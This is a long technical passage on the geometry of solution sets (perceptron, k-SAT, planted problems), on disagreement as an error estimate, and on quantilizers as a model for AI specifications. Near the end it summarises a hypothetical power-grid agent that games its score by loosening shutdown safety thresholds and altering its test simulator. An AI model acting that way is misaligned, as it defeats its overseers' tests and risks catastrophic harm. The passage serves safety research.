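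Planting a solution in the original perceptron leaves a detectable trace at every density, so that method can't be used here. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, from October 2026, instead lets the number of constraints vary at random, so that constraints excluding different sets of candidates occur independently. Since a constraint can only remove solutions, one can then bound the share of solutions that have a near neighbour without knowing how many solutions there are. The paper proves that, for every density and margin, with probability at least $1 - e^{-c\sqrt{N}}$, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt{N}}$ of the solutions have no other solution within $\delta N$ reversals, where $c$ and $\delta$ are positive constants. Physicists had predicted this since the late 1980s.

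### The solutions that fast algorithms return

A search that improves its weights little by little should have trouble finding an isolated solution, since nothing nearby indicates where it is. For a margin of zero, some algorithms still provably find solutions at low densities, although many researchers took isolation as a sign that the whole problem was intractable. An algorithm that Kim and Roche devised in the 1990s works up to a density of 0.005, and *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) extended the range to 0.1. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for densities close to 0.833.

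Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that at low densities both versions contain a very unusual cluster of solutions, which are connected by single reversals and stretch across almost the whole space of weights. In the symmetric version, the cluster contains two solutions that differ in every weight. They also give an algorithm that finds solutions in such a cluster in about $N^2$ steps. For the symmetric version, it first sets most of the weights arbitrarily, then picks out the patterns whose sums are furthest from zero. It gives each weight in the next block the sign that would bring most of these sums closer to zero. The algorithm repeats this with fewer and fewer patterns until all the sums are within bounds. The proof applies only at extremely low densities. For $\kappa = 1$, its constant works out at about three patterns per billion weights.

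Another of their theorems helps explain where large clusters come from. Almost all the solutions that meet a stricter margin belong, under the looser margin, to clusters that span a fixed fraction of the weights. In the example with 10,000 weights and $\kappa = 1$, a solution that also meets the stricter condition $\kappa = 0.9$ agrees with each pattern in 4,955 to 5,045 positions, so any five of its weights can be reversed without breaking a constraint for $\kappa = 1$. But with 10,000 patterns, only about one in $10^{336}$ solutions for $\kappa = 1$ meets the stricter condition.

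A fast algorithm could still sometimes return an isolated solution. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable algorithms, whose output changes in only a vanishing fraction of the weights when the patterns change very slightly, cannot do so reliably. Suppose such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability $s$. After a slight random change to the patterns, its new output is close to the old one, so with probability about $s$ the neighbourhood of the old output contains exactly one solution to the new problem.

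Now divide that neighbourhood into two parts, each with a fair chance of containing a solution. All the candidates in it resemble each other, so if one of them meets every constraint, the others become more likely to do so as well. Gong and colleagues show that the neighbourhood contains two or more solutions with probability at least $2s^2/9$. It cannot contain exactly one and also several, so

$$\frac{2s^2}{9} \le 1 - s,$$

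which gives $s \le 0.842$. That is a weak limit by itself, but a second theorem is much stronger. If a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability approaching 1, then the probability that it finds an isolated one approaches zero. The Kim–Roche algorithm is stable in this sense.

Together with the isolation theorem, this means that almost every solution of the original perceptron lacks near neighbours, while practically every solution that a reliable stable algorithm returns has them. The corresponding result for the symmetric version is weaker because it covers isolation only up to slightly fewer than $\sqrt{N}$ reversals. Neither result applies to algorithms that are not stable.

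### Local entropy

Physicists had suspected this for some years, because the solutions that algorithms found did not match the calculations for typical ones. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2023) lists several differences, including that algorithmic solutions usually lie in dense groups and that their sums $g_a \cdot w$ are distributed differently from those of typical solutions.

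To study these rare solutions, physicists changed the base distribution. The local entropy of a candidate $w$ is

$$S_d(w) = \frac{1}{N}\log_2\big(\text{number of solutions within } dN \text{ reversals of } w\big).$$

One draws each solution $w$ with probability proportional to $2^{\,yN S_d(w)}$, which is the number of solutions in its neighbourhood raised to the power $y$. Setting $y = 0$ makes every solution equally likely, and higher values favour regions with more solutions.

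In a made-up example with 100 weights, suppose there are $2^{60}$ isolated solutions, each alone in its neighbourhood, and $2^{30}$ clustered ones, each with $2^{20}$ solutions in its neighbourhood. A uniform draw picks a clustered solution about once in a billion tries. Under the new weighting, the isolated solutions still have a total weight of $2^{60}$, while the clustered ones have $2^{30+20y}$. At $y = 1$ the clustered solutions have about a thousandth of the total weight, and at $y = 2$ they have 99.9 per cent of it.

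*Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) applies this weighting to the binary perceptron with a margin of zero. In its calculations, the candidates with the highest local entropy lie in regions so dense with solutions that almost every set of weights very close to them is also a solution. Near a density of 0.77, the equations stop having a solution at some distances, and the paper tentatively interprets this as the dense region breaking into pieces. These physics calculations are not entirely consistent, because they give a slightly negative value for a quantity that cannot be negative. But the paper also presents a search algorithm that looks only at local entropy and ignores how many constraints its current weights violate. The algorithm found solutions in a small number of steps where simulated annealing,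 a standard method that directly reduces the number of violations, needed extremely long runs or failed.

Local entropy is still an imperfect guide to what a search can reach. The solutions around a candidate may be numerous but themselves isolated, and a search that moves through solutions by single reversals cannot use them. Barbier (2025), in *Finding the right path*, therefore weights each solution by neighbours that also have many neighbours, and so on through several layers. In simulations of the symmetric perceptron, an algorithm that targets such solutions succeeded up to roughly the margin that the calculation predicts. Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, proved a formula for local entropy around solutions that meet a stricter margin, for very low densities and under an assumption about how much the entropy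 fluctuates.

### Isolated solutions in k-SAT with long clauses

In ordinary k-SAT, unused variables keep any solution from being completely isolated, but this changes if the clauses get longer as the number of variables, $N$, grows. In *Solution-Space Geometry of Logarithmic-Width K-SAT and Self-Referential Hardness*, Zhao (2026) studies clauses of length $K = (1+\varepsilon)\log_2 N$, rounded up. The normalised density $\theta$ is the number of clauses divided by the number at which the average number of solutions falls to one, so a formula has about $2^{(1-\theta)N}$ solutions.

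With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\theta = 0.8$ and $N = 1{,}024$ variables, it takes about 595 million clauses of 20 variables each to reach this density, because each clause excludes such a small fraction of the assignments. About $2^{0.2N}$, or $2^{205}$, solutions remain.

The main step of Zhao's proof counts the solutions at each distance from a given one. After reversing $h$ variables, a clause can fail only if it contains at least one of them. If $\rho(h)$ is the probability that a random clause contains none, the expected number of solutions at distance $h$ is very nearly

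$$\binom{N}{h}\, 2^{-\theta N (1-\rho(h))}.$$

The first factor is the number of candidates at that distance, and the second is the chance that each is a solution. In the example they come to:

| Variables reversed | Candidates | Chance that each is a solution | Expected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{10}$ | $2^{-16}$ | $2^{-6}$ |
| 2 | $2^{19}$ | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-13}$ |
| 10 | $2^{78}$ | $2^{-147}$ | $2^{-69}$ |
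| 100 | $2^{468}$ | $2^{-716}$ | $2^{-248}$ |
| 250 | $2^{816}$ | $2^{-816}$ | about 0.8 |
| 300 | $2^{888}$ | $2^{-818}$ | $2^{70}$ |

Once $h$ is a sizeable fraction of $N$, almost every clause contains a reversed variable, so moving further away barely lowers a candidate's chance of being a solution, while the number of candidates keeps growing. The expected number of solutions at distance $xN$ is about $2^{[H(x)-\theta]N}$, where $H$ is the entropy function from the random-subcube model. This number reaches one where $H(x) = 0.8$, at $x = 0.243$. A typical solution's nearest other solution is therefore about $0.243N$ reversals away, or roughly 250 in the example.

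The calculation strictly describes a planted solution, but it also applies to a random one because the number of solutions is nearly always very close to its average. For $\varepsilon = 1$, Zhao proves that typical solutions are isolated at every $\theta$ between 0.5 and 1, and that the formula for the distance is exact when $\theta$ is above about 0.676.

In the first row of the table, about one solution in 64 is an exception, with another solution a single reversal away. That makes about $2^{199}$ exceptions. Their share of all solutions is roughly $N^{-0.6}$, so with a million variables it falls to about one in 4,000. The share shrinks so slowly that the exceptions have the same entropy density as the whole set, 0.2 bits per variable, and comparing entropy densities alone would not show which kind of solution is typical. In the perceptron the exceptions are much rarer, and solutions with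 exponentially many near neighbours are an exponentially small share.

### Finding a solution and sampling one

Only a sampler gives reliable evidence about typical solutions, because an algorithm that just finds solutions may return the same kind every time. A uniform sampler has to return each kind in proportion to its share of the solution set. In practice samplers are allowed a small error $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to Zhao's), so the probability that an output has a given property may differ by at most $\varepsilon$ from the share of solutions that have it.

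Guess-and-check samples solutions exactly uniformly, but it is far too slow to use. For a perceptron with 1,000 weights, a margin of zero and a density of 0.1, it would typically need at least about $2^{100}$ draws. Efficient search algorithms can find solutions at this density, but nothing ensures that they sample them uniformly.

In October 2026, He and colleagues gave an algorithm that samples solutions of random k-SAT almost uniformly for $k \ge 2^{20}$ at densities up to $2^k/k^{16}$, in a time that grows only slightly faster than $N^2$. It first separates out a core, made up of variables that appear in unusually many clauses and variables that those strongly influence. The core splits into small groups, which the algorithm redraws one at a time, giving more weight to values that leave more ways of completing the solution. It then fills in the remaining variables. The main approach of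 the proof came from ChatGPT. Among earlier samplers, the first to work at densities exponential in $k$ reached only about $2^{k/300}$, and a later one came within a power of $k$ of the satisfiability threshold, but the exponent in its running time increased with both $k$ and the density.

Search algorithms provably find solutions at much higher densities than the new sampler covers, up to about $2^k \ln k/k$, which is close to where the solution set breaks into clusters. At $k = 2^{20}$, this limit is about $2^{304}$ times the sampler's, although He and colleagues say they made little effort to optimise their constants. Between the two limits, algorithms can find solutions efficiently, but no fast algorithm has been proved to draw typical ones. Krzakala and colleagues conjectured that a broad class of random-walk methods samples correctly up to the clustering threshold and no further.

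For the symmetric perceptron, there is evidence that fast sampling is impossible at any density. *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (El Alaoui and Gamarnik, 2024) proves that no stable algorithm can sample its solutions even approximately uniformly, and neither can Boolean circuits of bounded depth and limited size. If the patterns change very slightly, almost every old solution differs from the nearest new one in a fixed fraction of the weights. A correct sampler's output would have to change by just as much, and a stable algorithm's output cannot. El Alaoui and Gamarnik believe that no polynomial-time sampler exists, but proving it would settle a major open question in complexity theory. The usual remedy, a random walk from solution to solution, fails because an isolated solution has no other solutions close enough to step to.

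### The overlap gap property

If isolation does not stop algorithms from finding perceptron solutions, something else must explain why they fail at higher densities. Abbe and colleagues proved that in the symmetric version, large clusters of solutions exist at every density below the threshold, including densities where no efficient algorithm is known, so a lack of large clusters doesn't explain the failure.

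The best-supported explanation is the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, it means that any two solutions are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance. The argument also requires this gap between solutions of slightly different instances. Suppose one runs a stable algorithm repeatedly while gradually replacing all the patterns with new, unrelated ones. The first and last outputs are far apart, but each step moves the output only a little, so at some stage its distance from the first output must fall inside the gap. Two solutions cannot be that distance apart, so the algorithm must fail at least once.

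An overlap gap is a condition on all solutions, whereas isolation describes only almost all of them, which leaves exceptions that an algorithm can use.

In *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022) proved a version of the overlap gap property for groups of $m$ solutions instead of pairs. For small $\kappa$, it holds from densities of order $\kappa^2\log_2(1/\kappa)$, while the best efficient algorithm works up to order $\kappa^2$. At $\kappa = 0.01$, ignoring constant factors, the algorithm works up to a density of about 0.0001, the property holds from about 0.0007, and solutions exist up to 0.14. The property therefore holds across nearly the whole range of densities where solutions exist but no known efficient algorithm finds them.

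Their theorem rules out stable algorithms. In other random problems, this class includes low-degree polynomials and approximate message passing, a widely used method that repeatedly passes estimates between variables and constraints. A separate theorem shows that online algorithms, which fix each weight using only the part of every pattern up to that position, fail at high enough densities. The algorithm that works up to order $\kappa^2$ is itself online.

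A problem can have an overlap gap and still be easy for some algorithms. Gong and colleagues cite work on optimisation problems where this happens. Problems with frozen solutions can also be easy. A well-known example is random systems of linear equations over 0 and 1, where Gaussian elimination finds a solution even when the solutions are frozen, although several kinds of algorithm that decide one variable at a time provably fail.

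### Well-connected solutions and the intended one

Nearly all policies permitted by a specification might be brittle, meaning that any small edit breaks a condition. By analogy with the perceptron, every policy that developers could obtain by training might still be robust. Conversely, trained policies might lack a reassuring property that typical policies have. Whether training differs in these ways from sampling permitted policies uniformly is an empirical question.

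The perceptron results don't support the conclusion that the rare, well-connected solutions are also the good ones. The large cluster that Abbe and colleagues found in the symmetric version contains two solutions that are exact opposites. If one were the intended solution, the other would have every weight wrong, yet a series of permitted single changes would still connect them. Membership of the cluster therefore cannot identify the intended solution.

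The intended solution might not be well connected. Barbier (2024), in *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, calculates that a planted solution of the symmetric perceptron is isolated if some of its sums lie at the permitted limit. If designers had such a solution in mind, stable algorithms would tend to miss it.

Some evidence points the other way. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues also studied perceptrons that learn from another perceptron's answers, so there is a correct rule to recover. Baldassi and colleagues found that solutions in wide, dense regions did considerably better on new inputs. In that setting, a well-connected solution is likely to be closer to the intended rule than a typical one, though it is still a different solution.

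## Whether the intended solution stands out from the rest

If designers write a specification carefully, the policy they intend meets every condition. A random formula isn't built around an intended solution, so the closest mathematical model of a specification is a planted problem, in which someone first picks a solution and then draws random constraints that it satisfies. A planted problem always has at least one solution, even at densities of constraints where a random problem has none.

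### What planting changes

To plant a solution in k-SAT, one picks an assignment $\sigma$ by tossing $N$ coins, then draws clauses at random and discards any that $\sigma$ violates. Every assignment satisfies the same number of formulas, $A$, so each pair of a formula and one of its solutions has the same probability, $1/(2^N A)$. For a formula $F$ with $Z(F)$ solutions, this gives

$$P(F) = \frac{Z(F)}{2^N A}, \qquad P(\sigma \mid F) = \frac{1}{Z(F)}.$$

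The equation on the right means that, given the formula, the planted solution is equally likely to be any of the formula's solutions. Someone who sees only the formula has a $1/Z(F)$ chance of picking it out, even with unlimited computing power.

Planting makes formulas with many solutions more likely to come up. If half of all random formulas had 10 solutions and the other half had 1,000, planting would produce the second kind 99 per cent of the time. Zhao's isolation theorem relies on a case where almost all formulas have nearly the same number of solutions, so this bias vanishes.

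In ordinary k-SAT the bias is detectable. The three literals in a 3-SAT clause can be true or false in eight combinations, and the planted assignment rules out only the one in which all three are false. Each literal is therefore true under the planted assignment with probability 4/7. If a variable appears 12 times, a majority vote among its literals gives the planted value 69 per cent of the time. Each variable's split between negated and unnegated literals is also more uneven than chance would produce, and over many variables this shows that someone planted a solution.

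### Quiet planting

In some problems, the intended solution leaves no such trace. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, studied graph colouring, where linked vertices must have different colours. They gave each vertex a random colour, which produced the "planted" colouring, and then added random links between vertices of different colours. According to their calculations, the resulting graph has the same properties as a purely random one up to the condensation threshold, apart from the existence of the planted colouring. They call this quiet planting. The planted colouring belongs to one of exponentially many clusters of colourings, and nothing distinguishes that cluster from the others. In a test with 100,000 vertices and five colours, a standard search algorithm made the same progress on planted and random graphs.

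Mathematicians have since proved much of this. An early theorem by Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan could transfer a result from planted to random problems only if exceptions were exponentially rare in the planted ones. *Planting colourings silently* (2014) proved a stronger relation, contiguity: any property that almost never holds in planted graphs almost never holds in random ones either. *Rigid colourings of hypergraphs and contiguity* (2018) did the same for hypergraphs, whose links join more than two vertices. *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* covers a broad class of problems, including graph colouring with three or more colours. It proves that below condensation, for a fixed number of constraints, the number of solutions varies only by a bounded factor, so the bias towards formulas with many solutions has little effect.

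Planting is quiet only up to the condensation point. Krzakala and Zdeborová calculate that beyond it, the planted cluster contains more solutions than all the others combined, so a typical solution resembles the planted one, up to a renaming of the colours. At a slightly higher density, only the planted cluster remains. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* reports that for a large class of problems, condensation is also where the constraints first contain enough information to recover something about the planted solution.

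Recovering the planted colouring can take far more constraints. With $q$ colours, it becomes easy to find when vertices have more than $(q-1)^2$ links on average. For ten colours that is 81 links, whereas the formulas for large $q$ put condensation at about 42.4 and the point where random graphs stop being colourable at about 42.7. None of the algorithms that Krzakala and Zdeborová tried could find a solution quickly between that point and $(q-1)^2$. With three colours there is no such gap, and planted colourings are easy to find at every density.

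By analogy, a specification could be tight enough that almost every permitted policy is close to the intended one, but developers might still have no practical way to find any of them.

### The exchange argument

The reasoning about planted formulas carries over to policies under two assumptions. The first is that the intended policy $\pi^*$ is itself a draw from the base distribution $P$. The second is that every policy that meets a specification $S$ would have been equally likely to lead its designers to write $S$. This holds, for example, if they pick situations at random and record the answers they want. Bayes' rule then gives, for every policy $\pi$ in the solution set,

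$$P(\pi^* = \pi \mid S) = \frac{P(\pi)}{P(S)}.$$

This is exactly the distribution that guess-and-check samples from. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are two policies that guess-and-check returns, then given the specification, $\pi^*$, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are three independent draws from the same distribution. One can exchange any two of them without changing an average. For any measure $d$ of how much two policies differ,

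$$\mathbb{E}\,[d(\pi^*, \pi_1)] = \mathbb{E}\,[d(\pi_1, \pi_2)].$$

So, on average, two random solutions differ from each other as much as each differs from the intended one. Physicists call this the Nishimori identity, and *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning* (2023) gives a general version for any number of draws. The identity is useful because anyone can compare two sampled policies without knowing what the designers wanted.

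Suppose the base distribution gives the answer "yes" in some open situation with probability 0.9. Two draws agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and each also agrees with the intended policy with probability 0.82. Always answering "yes" would be right 90 per cent of the time, so a random solution is not the best guess at the intention. However, if "yes" has probability $q$, a random solution is wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most twice the error of the best guess.

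### When the assumptions fail

In *Bayes-optimal inference for spreading processes on random networks* (2023), the identity depends on knowing both the prior distribution and the process that generated the observations. For a specification, these are the distribution of possible intentions and the way designers turn an intention into conditions, and assumptions about either can be wrong.

If sampled policies output "yes" in an open situation 99 per cent of the time, but designers want "yes" in only 10 per cent of them, two samples agree with each other 98 per cent of the time, while each agrees with the designers only 11 per cent of the time. The samples' close agreement comes from the base distribution and is not evidence of what the designers intended.

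The identity can also fail because of how designers choose their conditions. If they want "no" in most situations, they may write down only the exceptions and intend "no" everywhere else. A uniform draw gives "yes" in those unlisted situations half the time.

One part of the argument holds without either assumption. When two policies give different answers, at least one differs from the intended answer, so their average error is at least half their rate of disagreement. For example, two policies that disagree in 20 per cent of situations are wrong in at least 10 per cent on average. A low rate of disagreement doesn't guarantee a low error, because both policies can be wrong in the same way.

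### A student and a teacher

The binary perceptron becomes a planted problem if another perceptron, the teacher, supplies the labels. The teacher's $N$ weights are random signs, and it labels $M$ random inputs. The student is drawn uniformly from all binary perceptrons that give these inputs the same labels. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) treats this as a model of inference in which both assumptions hold by construction, so the exchange argument applies exactly.

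The student's error is the probability that it disagrees with the teacher on a new input. As *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* explains, the error depends only on the angle between the two sets of weights. If $R$ is the number of weights on which they agree minus the number on which they differ, divided by $N$, the error for large $N$ is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R.$$

A student that shares 85 per cent of the teacher's weights has $R = 0.7$ and an error of 25 per cent. Solving the standard physics equations for this model numerically gives the following curve:

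| Examples per weight | Weights shared with the teacher | Error on new inputs | Students left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $2^N$ |
| 0.25 | 58% | 45% | $2^{0.76N}$ |
| 0.5 | 65% | 41% | $2^{0.54N}$ |
| 0.75 | 71% | 36% | $2^{0.33N}$ |
| 1.0 | 78% | 31% | $2^{0.15N}$ |
| 1.2 | 83% | 27% | $2^{0.03N}$ |
| above 1.25 | 100% | 0% | only the teacher |

By the exchange argument, the middle two columns also describe two random students compared with each other.

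Just before the jump, a typical student still gets about a quarter of new inputs wrong. The jump comes at 1.245 examples per weight according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), and at 1.249 according to *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017). The 2017 paper also proved that the jump exists, which only non-rigorous calculations had supported before. Its theorem is about the best possible predictor, but a random student makes at most twice as many errors, so its error drops to zero at the same point.

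The error jumps because the examples eliminate the students closest to the teacher first. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, a student that differs from the teacher in one weight disagrees with it on at least 2 per cent of inputs, so its chance of matching all 1,000 labels is below two in a billion. There are only 1,000 such students, so it is very unlikely that any survive. A student that differs in 220 weights has a far smaller chance, about $2^{-537}$, but there are about $2^{755}$ of them, so many survive. More examples eliminate these distant students too, and by then no students remain between them and the teacher. The teacher is as isolated as a typical student, as the exchange argument requires.

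The jump depends on the weights being binary. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions* finds that the error falls smoothly when the weights are continuous. A unique solution can also be hard to find. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four algorithms that recover a binary teacher, but not reliably between about 1.0 and 1.5 examples per weight. Just above the jump, the examples therefore identify the teacher completely, but no known fast algorithm reliably finds it.

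### How many conditions it takes

The jump cannot come before one example per weight. With $M$ yes-or-no labels there are at most $2^M$ sets of answers, but there are $2^N$ possible teachers. If $M$ is well below $N$, most teachers give the same answers as many others, so the labels are not enough to identify the right one.

The same count works for any specification. If a share $p$ of the remaining candidates meet a new condition, it removes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Given the specification, the intended policy has probability $P(\pi^*)/P(S)$. For a random draw to return it at least half the time, the conditions together must remove at least

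$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(\pi^*)} - 1$$

bits. Under a uniform base distribution over 1,000 yes-or-no answers, that is 999 bits. A distribution that favours simple policies requires fewer bits if the intended policy is simple, which is the basis of the bounds for learners with a simplicity bias.

How much uncertainty about the intended solution a condition can remove depends on its form. The answer to a yes-or-no question removes at most one bit on average. A demonstration that selects one reply out of 1,024 can remove ten bits. A clause in planted 4-SAT removes 0.093 bits, so identifying the planted solution takes at least 10.7 clauses per variable.

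These are lower bounds because conditions overlap. The first example halves the number of perceptron students, removing one bit, but at 1.2 examples per weight the remaining students already agree on most inputs, so another example removes only about 0.6 bits. That is why the perceptron needs 1.25 examples per weight instead of one. Conditions in other specifications can overlap much more, and a condition that earlier ones already imply removes nothing. For example, if every remaining policy already shows a behaviour, a thousand more tests of it would bring the designers no closer to their intended policy.

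### Disagreement between trained networks

Training doesn't sample from a known base distribution, so whether disagreement matches error in practice is an empirical question. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The rates on new pictures, averaged over 100 networks, were:

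| What differed between the two networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The two networks could have disagreed on anywhere from none of the pictures, if they made the same mistakes, to about 67 per cent, if they never erred on the same picture. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate in every case, though about three points below it when both networks had learned from the same pictures.

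Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates match on average if the networks as a group are calibrated. For instance, among pictures that 70 per cent of the networks label "cat", 70 per cent must be cats. The correct label then behaves like the answer of one more network, as in the exchange argument. They did not prove that training produces calibrated groups. When they tested networks on pictures in a different style from those used in training, the rates often roughly matched but sometimes did not. For example, they did not match when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches.

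A year later, Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, pointed out that the method is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and was worse still on pictures from another source. This is a serious problem for a specification, because the situations it leaves open may be quite unlike the tested ones.

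Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard (33 per cent if choosing at random) and 42 per cent on the other (13 per cent at random). More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

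Shared mistakes make the disagreement between models too low an estimate of their error rate. Suppose two models each get 30 questions out of 100 wrong, 24 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those 24. They disagree on about 22 questions, so using disagreement as the error rate would miss more than a quarter of each model's errors. In a far more extreme case from the data of Kim and colleagues, two models were both wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of those.

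Disagreement between models still helps to find individual mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how much probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

Mistakes that both models make are harder to catch. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to judge true and false claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

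Gorbett and colleagues can prove some of these shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both statements, each has accepted a false one. Gorbett and colleagues give an illustration in which both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true statement, so the check proves 6 of the 10 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false statement, which looks the same as a correct answer to someone who doesn't know which statement is true.

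## Drawing at random from the policies that score well enough

Many specifications consist of a score and a pass mark. For example, a company might accept any support chatbot that test users rate at least 4.5 out of 5 on average. A typical solution is a typical policy that passes, and it can differ from the intended policy in many ways without doing any harm. How much harm or good it does depends on the base distribution and on how strict the pass mark is. One theorem holds for every score and every base distribution, so it applies directly to AI policies, while the results on random formulas apply only by analogy.

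### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, proposed AI systems called quantilizers that make such draws on purpose. A quantilizer ranks actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The fraction is measured by probability, so a 0.01-quantilizer draws from the best-scoring actions that together make up 1 per cent of the base distribution. At $q = 1$ it samples the whole base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser, which always takes the top-scoring action. Taylor wanted an alternative to maximisers because a score rarely covers everything its designers care about. For example, a score that counts only trading profits doesn't penalise a system for causing a market crash.

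If a share $q$ of the base distribution meets the pass mark, guess-and-check samples the same distribution as a $q$-quantilizer. But the designers of a specification choose the mark directly, rather than choosing $q$ and deriving the mark from it as a quantilizer's designers do, and they may never learn what $q$ is.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability of policy $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. As under any specification, policies that fail drop to zero and those that pass become $1/q$ times as probable. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a lemma, $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$, which also covers ties at the mark. If $c(a)$ is the harm that policy $a$ does, and is never negative, then

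$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose one base policy in a million is harmful. With $q = 0.001$, at most one passing policy in a thousand is harmful, even if every harmful policy scores above the mark. With $q$ equal to one in a billion, the formula gives a limit of 1,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Harmful policies are then a thousand times more common than passing ones, so every passing policy could be harmful.

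Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a rule gave some action $a$ a probability above $D(a)/q$, all the harm might lie in that one action, and the guarantee would fail. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore stay within this cap, and the highest expected score under the cap comes from giving the best-scoring actions their maximum probability first.

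Developers already use something similar when they sample $N$ answers from a language model and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. A given answer $a$ can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ samples, which has probability at most $N D(a)$. The expected harm is therefore at most $N$ times that of the base model, so best-of-1,000 has the same guarantee as a 0.001-quantilizer.

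### Loose marks and strict marks

When half of the base distribution passes, harm at most doubles. The inequality also holds for good effects. If one base policy in a million is useful, at most two in a million of the passing policies are. A very loose specification thus yields policies much like those in the base distribution, so if most base policies are harmless and useless, most solutions are too.

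*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes policies chosen without any information as "useless but benign". A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and stays down. An agent that takes random actions on an energy grid's software is unlikely to get even one change accepted, because that takes considerable skill. But if the base distribution is a capable language model, a loose specification leaves the model about as useful and as dangerous as before.

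Each halving of the pass rate doubles the upper limit on the chance of drawing a harmful policy. In the example with one harmful policy in a million, no guarantee is left after 20 halvings, or 20 bits. Singling out the intended policy took at least 999 bits in the example with 1,000 yes-or-no answers, so the safety of a specification that strict has to come from its conditions.

A weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If the score has nothing to do with harm, one passing policy in a million is harmful wherever the mark is, and if harmful policies score badly, a higher mark removes them. The exact relation is

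$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{harm and pass})}{P(\text{pass})} \le \frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{pass})}.$$

The bound is reassuring only when base policies pass much more often than they do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes quantilizers as "limited optimization" and gives the similar rationale that a system probably has to optimise harder to find a way to cheat its score than to find the behaviour its designers want. This may be false for very ambitious tasks, and some writers argue that most plans that succeed at such tasks are dangerous.

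Marklund and colleagues study the opposite extreme, an agent that knows its environment and maximises an imperfect score. They imagine an agent running a power grid that is scored on reducing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then alters the simulator, which risks a catastrophic blackout. Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information about the designers' preferences that the score must contain to prevent such results. For illustration, suppose pursuing an arbitrary goal achieves a value of about 0.001, safety requires 0.5, and even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any particular outcome. The score must then contain about four million bits. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes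 to share a value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous.

They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent multiplies the probability of each base policy by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$, where $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure, instead of applying a sharp cut-off. However little information the designers can supply, some score and some moderate $\lambda$ will make the agent do better than the base distribution. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find either.

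### When the score is true value plus error

Suppose a policy's score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is an error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then on average half of any given score is true value. The top thousandth of policies have an average score of 4.76 and an average true value of 2.38. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the true value, on average only a tenth of the score is true value, but raising the required score still raises the average true value without limit.

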